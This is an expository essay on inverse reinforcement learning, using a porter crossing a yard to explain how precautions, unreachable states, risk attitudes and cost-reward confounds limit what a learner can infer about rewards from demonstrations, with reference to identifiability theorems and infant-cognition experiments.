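Methods that use neural networks have the same problem. Many recent ones look for a reward that is high for the expert's behaviour and low for the learner's, and the regularizer determines which measure of the difference between the two, or *divergence*, this corresponds to. *LS-IQ* (2023) points out that if the divergence is unbounded, the optimal reward is too, which makes training unstable. It instead compares the expert with an even mixture of the expert and the learner. That divergence can't exceed one half, which keeps the rewards bounded. This is a sensible way to train a robot to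 walk, but the bound was chosen to stabilize training and doesn't show how much anyone would mind stepping on X.

### How precautions reveal the size of a loss

People give away more about a danger when they pay to reduce it. Suppose that on icy mornings the porter has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sliding from path A onto X. Spreading grit costs 2 points of effort and removes the risk. Write $L$ for the loss from landing on X, so that $r_X = -L$. Without grit, the expected loss is $L/1000$. A porter who is *risk-neutral*, meaning one who cares only about the expected return, and who knows the odds will spread the grit only if

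$$2 \le \frac{L}{1000}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \ge 2{,}000$$

More generally, giving up reward $c$ to lower the probability of the loss by $\Delta q$ implies that $L$ is at least $c/\Delta q$, and refusing to do so implies that $L$ is at most $c/\Delta q$. If the same porter runs out of grit and won't give up a reward of 5 to fetch more, the loss is at most 5,000. From these two decisions we can infer that $r_X$ is between −5,000 and −2,000, which we could not infer from any number of ordinary crossings.

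In choosing between paths A and B, the porter weighs one point of convenience against all of $L$, so the choice is obvious once $L$ is more than a few points. In deciding about grit, the porter weighs 2 points against a thousandth of $L$. That decision stays close until $L$ is in the thousands, so it is still sensitive to $L$ at values where the choice of path no longer is.

This works even if the porter isn't perfectly rational. With $\beta = 1$, a porter for whom $L = 20$ spreads grit on 12% of icy mornings, and one for whom $L = 20{,}000$ almost always does. Three independent mornings with grit favour the larger loss by about 560 to 1. Without the precautions, a learner would need hundreds of millions of crossings to get meaningful evidence.

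A precaution also stops being informative once the loss is large enough to justify it easily. The porter would spread grit every icy morning whether the loss was 20,000 or 2 million. To tell these apart, the learner needs to see how the porter treats a less likely risk. If the porter gave up 2 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of the loss, that would imply a loss of at least 2 million.

Precautions that come in degrees can give both a lower and an upper limit on the loss $L$. Suppose the porter has a 1-in-100 chance of sliding onto X when walking normally, 1 in 1,000 when walking slowly, and 1 in 10,000 when walking very slowly. Compared with walking normally, the porter loses 2 points by walking slowly and 5 by walking very slowly. A porter who walks slowly thought the first reduction in risk was worth 2 points, so $L$ is at least $2/0.009$, or about 220, but thought the second was not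 worth another 3 points, so $L$ is at most $3/0.0009$, or about 3,300. A porter who walks very slowly gives only a lower limit, since there is no slower option to reject.

### The careful expert on a cliff

In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning struggles to separate catastrophic outcomes, such as injuring a person, from merely undesirable ones, but that people become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. Hanslope's summary of the project gives the example of a robot operator who takes more care when another person enters the robot's work area. The recordings may contain no injuries, but they still show the operator taking more care. Hanslope and Aitchison tested this idea in a simulated grid of 4 by 6 squares with a cliff.

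They first tried standard maximum-entropy inference on a version of the grid where every move went exactly where the expert intended. After 10,000 rollouts, or complete runs through the grid, the method still underestimated the penalty for the cliff. The yard example helps explain why. If nobody goes over the edge, 10,000 runs can establish only a modest upper limit on the cliff's reward, and an estimate that falls logarithmically with the number of updates will usually stop well short of a very large penalty.

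In Hanslope and Aitchison's version, the expert also chose how careful to be, from 14 levels, with greater care taking more effort. That effort is wasted where there is nothing to fall off, so an expert who takes care near the cliff gives some evidence of how bad the fall would be. Hanslope and Aitchison could use these choices to distinguish a catastrophic outcome from an undesirable one, with 100 simulated rollouts instead of 10,000. They then tried the method with 10 rollouts by a human, one of the two authors.

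This is encouraging evidence for the principle, but it comes from a very small world. Hanslope and Aitchison fixed the costs of the actions in advance, and the method uses those costs to convert a level of care into a size of loss. In a real yard, the learner would have to estimate the cost to the porter of slowing down, and an estimate twice too high would make the inferred loss twice too high. They also used no regularizer and capped rewards at 1,000, so the cap limited how large a penalty the method could report. The human test is the weakest part, because the ten runs were done by an author, who knew what the carefulness levels were for. They are little evidence of whether ordinary operators adjust their care so closely to the danger.

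Little later work exists. Hanslope's doctoral thesis, *Catastrophic events in robotics and climate* (2026), presents the carefulness formulation as its first contribution, then moves on to cleaning weather data and predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones. A test with many people who don't know its purpose, in a task where the true size of the loss is known, would be far more informative than a larger grid.

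### Odds and attitudes to risk

The calculation for grit gave a loss of 2,000 by assuming that the porter knew the odds and was risk-neutral, but either assumption could be wrong. If the porter believes that the chance of sliding onto X is 1 in 100, paying 2 implies a loss of 200. The decision depends on the product of the believed probability and the loss, so a tenfold mistake about the porter's beliefs produces a tenfold mistake about $L$. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) object that the usual models assume fixed odds, although people behave differently when the odds are ambiguous. They instead represent a person by a set of subjectively distorted probabilities.

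Dislike of risk can distort the answer even more. Suppose the porter judges each outcome $x$ by the utility $-e^{-ax}$, a standard formula in which a larger $a$ means a stronger aversion to risk. Paying 2 to remove the 1-in-1,000 chance then implies

$$L \ge \frac{1}{a}\log\left(1 + 1000\,(e^{2a} - 1)\right)$$

As $a$ approaches zero, the smallest possible loss returns to 2,000. With $a = 0.01$, it is about 305, even though the porter is only mildly cautious and would give up just half a point to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses 10 points. With $a = 0.1$, the porter would give up 4.3 points to avoid the same coin toss, and would spread grit even if the loss were only 54. The learner sees the same behaviour in all these cases, but its estimate of the smallest possible loss varies by a factor of almost 40.

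In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) observe that most inverse reinforcement learning models assume risk neutrality. They separate the reward, which describes the task, from a utility function, which describes the person's attitude to risk, and prove that the utility function does not affect the optimal behaviour when the environment is deterministic. An optimal porter's choice between paths A and B therefore depends on $r_X$ alone, while the choice about grit depends on both $r_X$ and the porter's attitude to risk. A learner who uses precautions to estimate the size of the loss must also account for that attitude, which is unknown.

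That unknown is hard to infer. Lazzati and Metelli show that even when the learner knows every reward and the demonstrator's complete policy, many utility functions can explain the same behaviour, and some of them make wrong predictions once the odds or the rewards change. A person's caution can also depend on earlier outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take a sure €50 over a gamble on €150 or nothing when they have earned nothing yet, but to gamble when they already have €1,000. They leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and the utility together, which the icy yard requires.

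Two states can also have the same average reward but different worst losses. A patch that deducts 20 points on every visit has the same expected reward as one that deducts 20,000 points once in a thousand visits and nothing otherwise, so a risk-neutral porter would avoid both to the same extent. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that methods based on expected returns can't distinguish such rewards. Their method infers a distribution of rewards for each action instead of one number. It searches for rewards under which the expert does at least as well as the learner across the whole range of returns, not just on average. In principle, this can recover a rare, heavy loss, but only if the loss affected what the expert did.

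More varied evidence helps with several of these problems. Lazzati and Metelli show that demonstrations in several environments narrow down a person's attitude to risk, and Chen and colleagues choose disturbances likely to expose parts of it that earlier demonstrations left unclear. In the yard, the learner could first watch how much grit the porter spreads beside a puddle whose penalty is known. If the porter gives up 2 points to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of a 50-point soaking, the grit beside X is no longer a reason to think that the penalty for X is in the thousands.

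## States the demonstrator could not reach

Suppose a fence surrounds X, so that path A is the only way to the storeroom. The porter then takes path A on every crossing. The probability of ten crossings without a visit to X is 1 whether $r_X$ is −5, 0 or 1,000, so the likelihood ratio between any two of these values is also 1. A learner who began with a 1% belief that X is bad still has a 1% belief after ten crossings, or after a million. When X was open, the same ten crossings raised that belief to 99.98%.

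The porter moves identically in both yards, so whether the learner can be nearly certain or learns nothing from those movements depends only on what it knows about the fence. A learner who is unsure about the fence should end up somewhere in between.

### What unlimited recordings leave open

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which reachability applies to single transitions $(s,a,s')$ as well as to states. A step off the fenced patch is *possible*, because anyone standing on the patch could take it, but it isn't reachable from the gate.

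Their first theorem concerns an endless record of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ fit that record equally well exactly when one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change. Two of these are potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among the outcomes of a random step, which the first section described. The third is a *mask* of the unreachable transitions:

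$$R'(s,a,s') \text{ may be any number at all if } (s,a,s') \text{ is unreachable}$$

The same holds for the maximum-entropy version of the model. A reward beyond the fence can affect only what the porter would do there, and the record contains no such behaviour.

A simple yard illustrates the theorem. Its three states are the gate, the storeroom and the fenced patch X. At the gate, the porter can carry a parcel to the storeroom by hand, for a return of −3, or use a trolley, for a return of −4. With $\beta = 1$, the porter carries 73% of parcels by hand, and with enough recordings the learner can measure the difference of 1 between the two returns to any precision. Walking from X to the storeroom gives a reward of $w$, but nobody ever stands on X, so $w = 1{,}000$ and $w = -1{,}000$ fit the recordings equally well.

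A perfectly optimal demonstrator leaves even more open, because such a demonstrator may never enter a state that is easy to reach. Now take the fence down and remove the trolley. The porter can go straight to the storeroom for a return of −4, or step onto X for a reward of $e$ and then walk to the storeroom for a reward of $w$. The porter always goes straight there. Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so going by X must be strictly worse:

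$$e + w < -4$$

The learner can infer nothing else about X from the recordings. A reward of $w = 1{,}000$ still fits them if the penalty for stepping onto X is more than 1,004. If the learner already knows that $e = -1$, it can infer that $w$ is below −3, but not how far below. If there were two ways off X, the learner could not tell from the recordings which one the porter would prefer.

The general theorem has the same form. A reward function $R'$ fits the recordings if there is a function $\Psi$ such that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

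$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality only for the actions that are best in $s$. $\Psi(s)$ turns out to be the value of $s$ under $R'$ when the demonstrator behaves optimally. In states the demonstrator visits, the best actions must be the ones in the recordings. In all other states they can be anything. In the example, $\Psi$ is 0 at the storeroom, $w$ at X and −4 at the gate, and the inequality for stepping onto X becomes $e + w < -4$. So rewards in unvisited states are free except that going there must not become attractive. A Boltzmann-rational porter in the same yard would sometimes cross X by mistake, and the frequency of those mistakes would reveal $e + w$ exactly.

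The learner could also ask the porter about X. Skalse and colleagues show that a person's comparisons of short clips of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, including the unreachable ones, if the clips can begin anywhere. Suppose the learner shows the porter a simulated walk across the fenced patch and asks whether doing nothing would be better. If the porter prefers doing nothing 95% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the reward for the walk is $\log(0.05/0.95)$, or about −2.9. Comparisons between whole trips from the gate can't provide this information, because no trip from the gate crosses X. The method assumes that the porter's inconsistency follows the Boltzmann formula and that the porter can judge ground they have never walked on.

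### Limited recordings

All these theorems assume unlimited data, which Skalse and colleagues list as a limitation. If the fence had a gap that was open on one crossing in a billion, X would be reachable, and an endless record would in theory determine $r_X$. But at 50 crossings a day, the gap would open about once in 55,000 years. After a million crossings without a visit, the likelihood ratio between $r_X = -5$ and $r_X = 0$ would be about 1.0007, so the record would reveal almost nothing more about $r_X$ than if the fence had no gap.

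A fixed set of recordings may also contain no examples of the actions that matter. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study a learner who has recordings of an optimal expert, and perhaps of other people, but can't collect any more. The goal is to find the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function compatible with the expert's behaviour. Earlier definitions required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never entered. Lazzati and colleagues require only that no other policy would bring a higher return from the start, so the learner doesn't need to know what the expert would do in those states.

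The learner still needs to know where the untried actions lead. Suppose the yard has a door that nobody opens in the recordings. The learner knows that it leads to the storeroom either over X, for a return of $-3 + r_X$, or through a coal cellar, for a return of $-3 + r_C$. The porter always takes path A, which has a return of −4, so $r_X$ is at most −1 if the door leads to X, and $r_C$ is at most −1 if it leads to the cellar.

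The learner can be sure that a reward function fits only if both numbers are at most −1, and can rule one out only if both are above −1. If $r_X = 1{,}000$ and $r_C = -2$, the learner can't tell, because this reward function fits only if the door leads to the cellar. Lazzati and colleagues use the same principle to define two sets. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit in every layout consistent with the recordings, and the larger set contains those that fit in at least one such layout. They prove that these are the tightest inner and outer limits on the feasible set that anyone can learn from such recordings, however many there are. *Reward Compatibility* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, still describes them this way.

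Recordings of a second person who wanders through the building opening doors would narrow the gap between the two sets. This person's preferences could be completely different from the porter's, since the recordings only need to show the layout.

A reward in the smaller set is always easy to find. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a reward of 0 for whatever the expert did and −1 for everything else makes the expert optimal, regardless of what is in the places the expert never went. But this reward would give the same −1 to a gold mine as to a bog, so a guaranteed fit is no evidence that a reward function is right about those places.

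*Offline Inverse RL* also includes a bound on how many recordings are enough. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of expert recordings needed to find every state the expert ever visits, with probability $1-\delta$, is

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\left(1/(1-\rho_{\min})\right)} \approx \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\rho_{\min}}$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the expert's rarest visit. For 95% confidence this is about $3/\rho_{\min}$, which is the rule of three again. Finding a state that the expert visits once in a billion trips takes about three billion trips.

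### When the fence comes down

If a storm blows the fence down after the robot has finished learning, the robot can take either path, and it should cross X if $r_X$ is above −1. Skalse and colleagues observe that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states in the new environment are very different. The robot's estimate of $r_X$ then depends mostly on the assumptions built into its learning algorithm.

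Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare how existing methods make such a choice. Many methods pick any reward that fits and act on it, which works if they happen to pick the right one. A worst-case method minimizes the greatest possible shortfall from the best available behaviour. Other methods minimize the average shortfall under a prior.

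The worst-case method isn't necessarily cautious, because its choice depends on the range of values the robot assumes for $r_X$. If the range is −10 to 10, crossing X could turn out 9 points worse than going round, and going round could turn out 11 points worse than crossing, so the robot crosses. If the range is −20 to 5, the figures are 19 and 6, and it goes round. A robot that averages over all the values in the range makes the same two decisions. The porter's behaviour doesn't affect any of these decisions. The robot has to assume *some* range, because without one the greatest possible shortfall is infinite whatever it does.

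Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards within a range favours some behaviours over others. Suppose the porter at the gate can go straight to the storeroom or step onto X, and there are two ways to get from X to the storeroom. If the reward for each of these four moves is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, there is a 64% chance that the best route goes over X. That route has an advantage before anybody has watched the porter, because the porter could choose the better of two exits from X.

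Lazzati and Metelli construct priors without this bias. They also derive a formula for the *centroid*, the average reward function in a bounded part of the feasible set, and show that the robot can plan with it instead of working out a separate policy for every reward that fits. This is reasonable when the robot has to act, but for ground that was behind a fence, the average still comes from the prior rather than from the porter's behavior.

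### When the odds change

A learned reward can also fail when the robot cannot reach any new places. Suppose a plank runs along the edge of X, and the porter slips off it onto X one time in ten. The recordings show that the porter uses the plank as often as path A, so the plank's average return must also be −4. Each row of this table fits that observation.

| Return if the porter stays on | Return if the porter slips | Average with a 10% chance of slipping | Average with a 50% chance of slipping |
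|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| −3 | −13 | −4 | −8 |
| 6 | −94 | −4 | −44 |

If the plank gets wet and the chance of slipping rises to 50%, the robot can't determine from the recordings whether to expect −4 or −44.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity has no limit. Let $\tau_1$ be the transition probabilities in the environment where the learning took place and $\tau_2$ those in the new one. Choose any number $L(s,a)$ for each state and action. There is then a reward function $R_2$ that has the same averages as the true reward under $\tau_1$, but for which

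$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,S')\right] = L(s,a) \quad \text{wherever } \tau_1(s,a) \neq \tau_2(s,a)$$

The proof uses two equations, one for the old average and one for the new. The unknowns are the rewards for the different outcomes, and there are at least two of them. The two sets of probabilities differ, so the equations never contradict each other.

The theorem shows that a misleading reward exists, but not that it is plausible. If the chance of slipping rises only from 10% to 11%, the average can fall by 40 points only if slipping is 4,000 points worse than staying on. A learner with good reason to rule out such a large loss is fairly safe from small changes in the odds.

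The theorem also requires that the reward for a step can depend on how the step ends. Many models attach the reward only to the state and action, which leaves nothing to redistribute. But this restriction doesn't fully solve the problem of the plank, because the loss from slipping becomes part of the value of X, and the learner still can't separate that loss from the reward for walking on the plank.

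### Watching the same person in several environments

A change in the odds can help the learner if the porter is still there to respond to it. Write $c$ for the reward for using the plank, and $v$ for the extra value, positive or negative, of ending up on X. With a 10% chance of slipping, the porter uses the plank on half of the crossings. On damp days the chance is 20%, and the porter uses it on 27% of crossings, which implies a return of −5. The learner now has two equations:

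$$c + 0.1v = -4, \qquad c + 0.2v = -5$$

The solution is $v = -10$ and $c = -3$, which is the second row of the table.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves the general result for maximum-entropy demonstrators whose rewards depend on the state and action. Two environments with the same rewards are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if their transition probabilities or the demonstrators' discount rates differ in the right way. The recovered reward can be very sensitive to errors when the two environments are similar. If the learner's estimate for damp days is wrong by 0.1, its estimate of $v$ is wrong by 1. If the chance of slipping on damp days were 11% instead of 20%, the same error would make the estimate of $v$ wrong by 10.

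*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) provides a test of whether two environments differ enough to identify the rewards from experts' behavior in them. A program can run the test before anyone collects data. It builds a matrix from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount rates and calculates the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With $n$ states, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2n - 1$. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, watching two experts was enough to identify the rewards when random moves replaced one expert's moves 40% of the time and the other's 20% of the time.

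A learner who can design the environments can use a more direct method, from Amin and Singh. The learner first offers the person choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and keeps the winners until it finds the best state. It finds the worst state the same way. For each of the other states, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. If the porter is indifferent between X and a gamble with a 30% chance of the worst state, $r_X$ is 70% of the way from the worst reward to the best. For 100 states and an accuracy of a thousandth of the reward range, this takes about 24 environments.

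Nobody can rebuild a real yard so freely, and offering people gambles on the worst state would often be unacceptable. Amin and Singh therefore also tested a learner that could only move walls, in simulated mazes of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best of the standard methods they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen to be as informative as possible, the largest error was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The learner saw what the simulated agent would do from every square, which is far more than it could see in a few recordings of a porter.

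Observing more environments does not help if X is behind a fence in all of them. Cao and colleagues assume that the demonstrator can reach every state, and they note that nothing can be learned about how good or bad a state is if nobody can enter it. If the learner opens the fence for one day, and the porter notices but still takes path A on ten independent crossings, those crossings provide more evidence about X than years of recordings from fenced yards.

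Some rewards stay hidden even when the demonstrator can reach every state. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what anybody does. A porter may hate rain, but no choice of path will stop it, so the porter's choices don't reveal how strong the dislike is. This ambiguity is often harmless. In a simulated grid with changing winds, the rewards remained ambiguous however many experts the researchers added, but four experts were enough to find the best behaviour under any other distribution of winds. The ambiguity would matter for a robot that could close a roof over the yard, because the robot would need to know how much the porter dislikes rain to decide whether closing it was worthwhile.

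The learner can also fill gaps by assuming that the reward depends on a few known features. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a model of a company's investment decisions with 400 states, where observing two experts was not enough to identify the rewards. Given the three features that made up the reward, the learner could recover it exactly. In the yard, the learner might assume that only the type of ground matters. If X is muddy, it can then estimate $r_X$ from how the porter treats mud elsewhere, even though X is behind a fence. The estimate will be badly wrong if the fence is there because of an old well under the mud.

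## Costly routes, irrelevant places and bad consequences

With the fence gone, the porter can step onto X on any crossing. Suppose the porter takes path B on 1.8% of crossings, and the learner has enough recordings to be sure of this figure. A porter with $r_X = -5$ would behave this way, but so would one who doesn't mind X and hates either the climb up to it or what comes after it.

### What the log-odds measure

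Dividing the Boltzmann probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(b\mid s)} = \beta\,\left[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $a$ leads to state $s'$, this return has three parts:

$$Q(s,a) = -c(s,a) + r(s') + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the step, $r(s')$ is the reward of the place it leads to, and $V(s')$ is the value of what follows. The learner can work out the difference between two totals from the recordings, but not the cost, reward and value that make up either one.

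Path A's return is −4, and path B's 1.8% share corresponds to log-odds of −4, so path B's return is −8. That is 5 points worse than in the original yard, where X was harmless. Each row of this table accounts for the 5 points.

| What the porter dislikes | Cost of the step onto X | Reward of X | Value of what follows | Return of path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The climb | 6 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| X itself | 1 | −5 | −2 | −8 |
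| What happens afterwards | 1 | 0 | −7 | −8 |

Observing more crossings would give a more precise estimate of the −8 but would not show how to divide it. The earlier calculations could assign all 5 points to X only because the learner already knew the other two numbers. Economists have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust find that both fields use the same formula for choice probabilities and that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour in either field.

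Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy demonstrator. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the observed probability of each action and $\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability of each next state. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then

$$f(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

is the only reward function that produces the observed behaviour and makes $v(s)$ the value of every state. (In this formula, $f$ combines the cost of the step with the reward of the destination.) The freedom to choose $v$ is potential shaping again.

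In the yard, without discounting, the storeroom has a value of 0, and the known return of path A fixes the gate's value at about −3.98. The formula then gives a reward of $-8 - v(X)$ for stepping onto X and $v(X)$ for walking on to the storeroom. The two rewards add up to −8 whatever $v(X)$ is, so the porter's behaviour stays the same.

Cao and colleagues also count how much information is missing. A yard with 100 squares and four moves from each has 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities at each square add up to 1, so the porter's behaviour provides only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each square.

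A learner can remove much of this freedom by assuming that the reward depends only on where the porter is, not on the move. The log-odds of two moves from the same square then depend only on the values of the squares they lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that, if each move has only one possible outcome, this assumption determines the reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of such comparisons connects every state to every other. Some behaviour fits no reward of this kind, so the learner can sometimes discover that the assumption is wrong. But if X is behind a wall and the model has no separate state for being on top of the wall, the assumption can lead the learner to mistake the porter's reluctance to climb for a dislike of the ground itself.

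### When the route is expensive

If path B goes over a high wall, its return might be $-12 + r_X$. A porter with no objection to X would use it on only 0.03% of crossings. The probability that the porter takes path A on all ten of ten crossings is 0.997 if X is harmless and 0.99998 if $r_X = -5$. The likelihood ratio is about 1.003, so a learner who was 1% confident that X is bad remains almost exactly 1% confident.

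The next table shows how the evidence from ten crossings by path A disappears as the penalty for taking that route increases. In every row, the bad X has a reward of −5.

| Return of path B if X is harmless | Share of crossings over a harmless X | Likelihood ratio after ten crossings | Belief that X is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 73% | 420,000 | 99.98% |
| −4 | 50% | 960 | 91% |
| −6 | 12% | 3.5 | 3.4% |
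| −8 | 1.8% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| −12 | 0.03% | 1.003 | 1.003% |

With the wall in place, the learner would need about 39,000 crossings without a visit to reach a ratio of 420,000. At 50 crossings a day, that would take over two years. A learner who doesn't know about the wall would calculate the same ratio after ten crossings and be badly overconfident.

Rawat and Rust describe a similar case in the car market. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, which has varied little, so sales records alone don't show what Danes would buy if the tax fell. Economists fitted a model of how people own and trade cars, then ran it with different tax rates. Their predictions depend heavily on the model's account of how buyers weigh costs, because the data contained little past variation in the tax.

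People seem to make a similar allowance for cost when they watch each other. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that humans assume from an early age that others choose whatever brings the most reward after subtracting its cost. Their formal version uses the Boltzmann rule and predicts that refusing a low-cost option is good evidence of a low reward, while refusing a high-cost one is poor evidence. When someone accepts an option, a higher cost instead makes the choice stronger evidence of a high reward. A single trip in which the porter climbs the wall to cross X is about 1,500 times more probable with $r_X = 8$ than with $r_X = 0$.

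Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review an experiment in which two-year-olds watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several attempts. At first the children judged the more skilful puppet to be nicer. After both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy, they judged the less skilful one to be nicer, although they still preferred to play with the more skilful one. Helping would have taken the skilful puppet very little effort, so its refusal was better evidence that it didn't want to help.

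Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015), in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, tested whether five-year-olds could separate cost from preference. In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack once. An observer can also infer that the strength of this preference is above zero but smaller than the cost of the extra distance.

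Another of their experiments is closer to the porter's case. The researchers told the children that one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and that another liked them equally, then put the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one. Both puppets took the cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers. Neither puppet had tried to climb, but the one that liked both snacks equally had no reason to. The children could infer the cost only because they knew the rewards, just as the learner in the yard can infer $r_X$ only if it knows the cost of the wall.

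Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest in their 2016 review that when people know neither the cost nor the reward, they usually assume that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only if this one fails. They stress that their theory describes how people understand behaviour, which may differ from how people really behave. For example, an observer who wrongly assumes that helping would have been easy may mistake a refusal for unkindness.

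### One patch among a thousand

X may also go unused because the porter has no particular reason to choose it. In a yard with 1,000 equally good patches, a porter who puts down one parcel per trip uses X on one trip in a thousand. If X is instead 5 points worse than the other patches, the porter uses it on about one trip in 150,000. Ten trips without a visit give a likelihood ratio of 1.01, which is almost no evidence that X is bad. After 3,000 trips without a visit, the ratio is about 20, which raises a 1% belief that X is bad to 17%.

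A learner that models each trip as a choice between X and one other patch would get a ratio of 960 from the same ten trips. It has the right rewards and $\beta$, but leaves out 998 of the options.

Even a ratio of 20 may not be enough to identify the bad patches when the learner has many to judge. If ten of the 1,000 are bad, the porter will leave about 58 unused after 3,000 trips. These will include nearly all the bad ones and about 48 harmless patches that the porter has missed by chance. A robot that avoided all 58 would be wrong about most of them. After 10,000 trips, the porter would probably have used every harmless patch, so an unused one would almost certainly be bad.

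The learner can get an answer in far fewer trips if it assumes, as it could for the fenced patch, that only the type of ground matters. Suppose 50 of the patches are muddy and the porter never uses any. A porter with no objection to mud would use a muddy patch on 5% of trips, so the ratio would reach about 20 after 60 trips instead of 3,000.

Small children also seem to consider how many alternatives there are. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review, 20-month-olds watched someone take three toy frogs in a row from a box of mostly ducks, and inferred that this person preferred frogs. They did not infer this when the box held mostly frogs. If a fifth of the toys were frogs, a person choosing at random would take three in a row less than 1% of the time. If four-fifths were frogs, it would happen about half the time, so chance could easily explain the lack of ducks.

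### A harmless ledge beside a drop

Let X now be a ledge beside a drop. The ledge is comfortable to walk on, with $r_X = 0$. Each time the porter walks along it, he has a 1% chance of falling and losing 500 points, so the expected loss is 5 points. Path B's return is −8, and the porter uses it on 1.8% of crossings, exactly as if the ledge itself were unpleasant.

If the learner blames the ledge instead of the drop, its predictions go wrong when the odds of a fall change, as they did for the wet plank. With a railing, path B's return rises to −3, but a robot that assumes $r_X = -5$ will still go round and lose a point. A robot that has worse balance than the porter and falls 10% of the time will expect a return of −8 from path B, when the actual figure is −53.

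Places some distance from the drop can also have a low value. If a corridor leads only to the ledge and is too narrow to turn round in, anyone who enters it has already taken on the risk, so its entrance has a low value. Some algorithms use this by computing the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the system can no longer be guaranteed to avoid the harmful ones.

Cao and colleagues argue that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted, which is like assuming that every state has the same value. Under that assumption, what follows the ledge can't explain why the porter avoids it, so the learner has to attribute the avoidance to the ledge itself.

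### Infants and deep trenches

Psychologists have studied whether people notice this kind of danger when nobody gets hurt. An earlier study by Liu (2017) modelled an observer who infers rewards by weighing them against costs. Ten-month-olds watched an animated character work harder for one goal than for another. They looked longer when the character later chose the goal it had worked less hard for, which suggests they hadn't expected this choice.

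In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) varied danger instead of effort. Their character jumped over trenches that differed in depth but not in width, so every jump took the same path and needed the same effort. A deeper trench only made the consequences of a fall worse, and the character never fell.

The first experiment tested 32 infants aged 13 months. The infants first saw a ball fall into three trenches. It stayed whole in the shallow one, broke into five pieces in the medium one and shattered in the deep one. To reach one goal, the character then jumped a shallow trench but refused to jump a medium one. To reach the other goal, it jumped a medium trench but refused a deep one. The test had no trenches, and the character approached each goal in turn. The infants looked for an average of 24.6 seconds when it chose the goal for which it had accepted less danger, and 21.5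 seconds when it chose the other.

Two further experiments tested whether infants expect others to avoid danger. The character could jump a shallow trench to reach one target or a deep trench to reach an identical one.

| Infants | Looking time for the deep jump | Looking time for the shallow jump |
|---|---|---|
| 30 infants aged 13 months | 26.5 seconds | 21.6 seconds |
| 42 infants aged 12 to 15 months, tested by video call | 22.4 seconds | 17.6 seconds |

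When a star appeared above each trench instead of the character, the infants did not look longer at the deep one, so they didn't simply find deep trenches more interesting. The video-call experiment also replaced the ball that broke with a soft one that recovered its shape, so the infants had not just learned to associate depth with breakage.

Results for ten-month-olds were mixed. A group of 32 showed no clear sign of inferring a goal's value from danger. In the test of avoidance, 30 infants in the laboratory looked longer at the deep jump, but 40 tested by video call showed no reliable difference in looking time. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to stand and walk may help infants understand the risk of falling.

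The evidence that one-year-olds expect others to avoid danger is fairly good, because the second group repeated the first group's result. The evidence that they can reason backwards, from the danger someone accepts to the value of the goal, comes from one group of 32 and a difference of three seconds. A learner watching the porter also has to reason backwards, which older children find surprisingly difficult.

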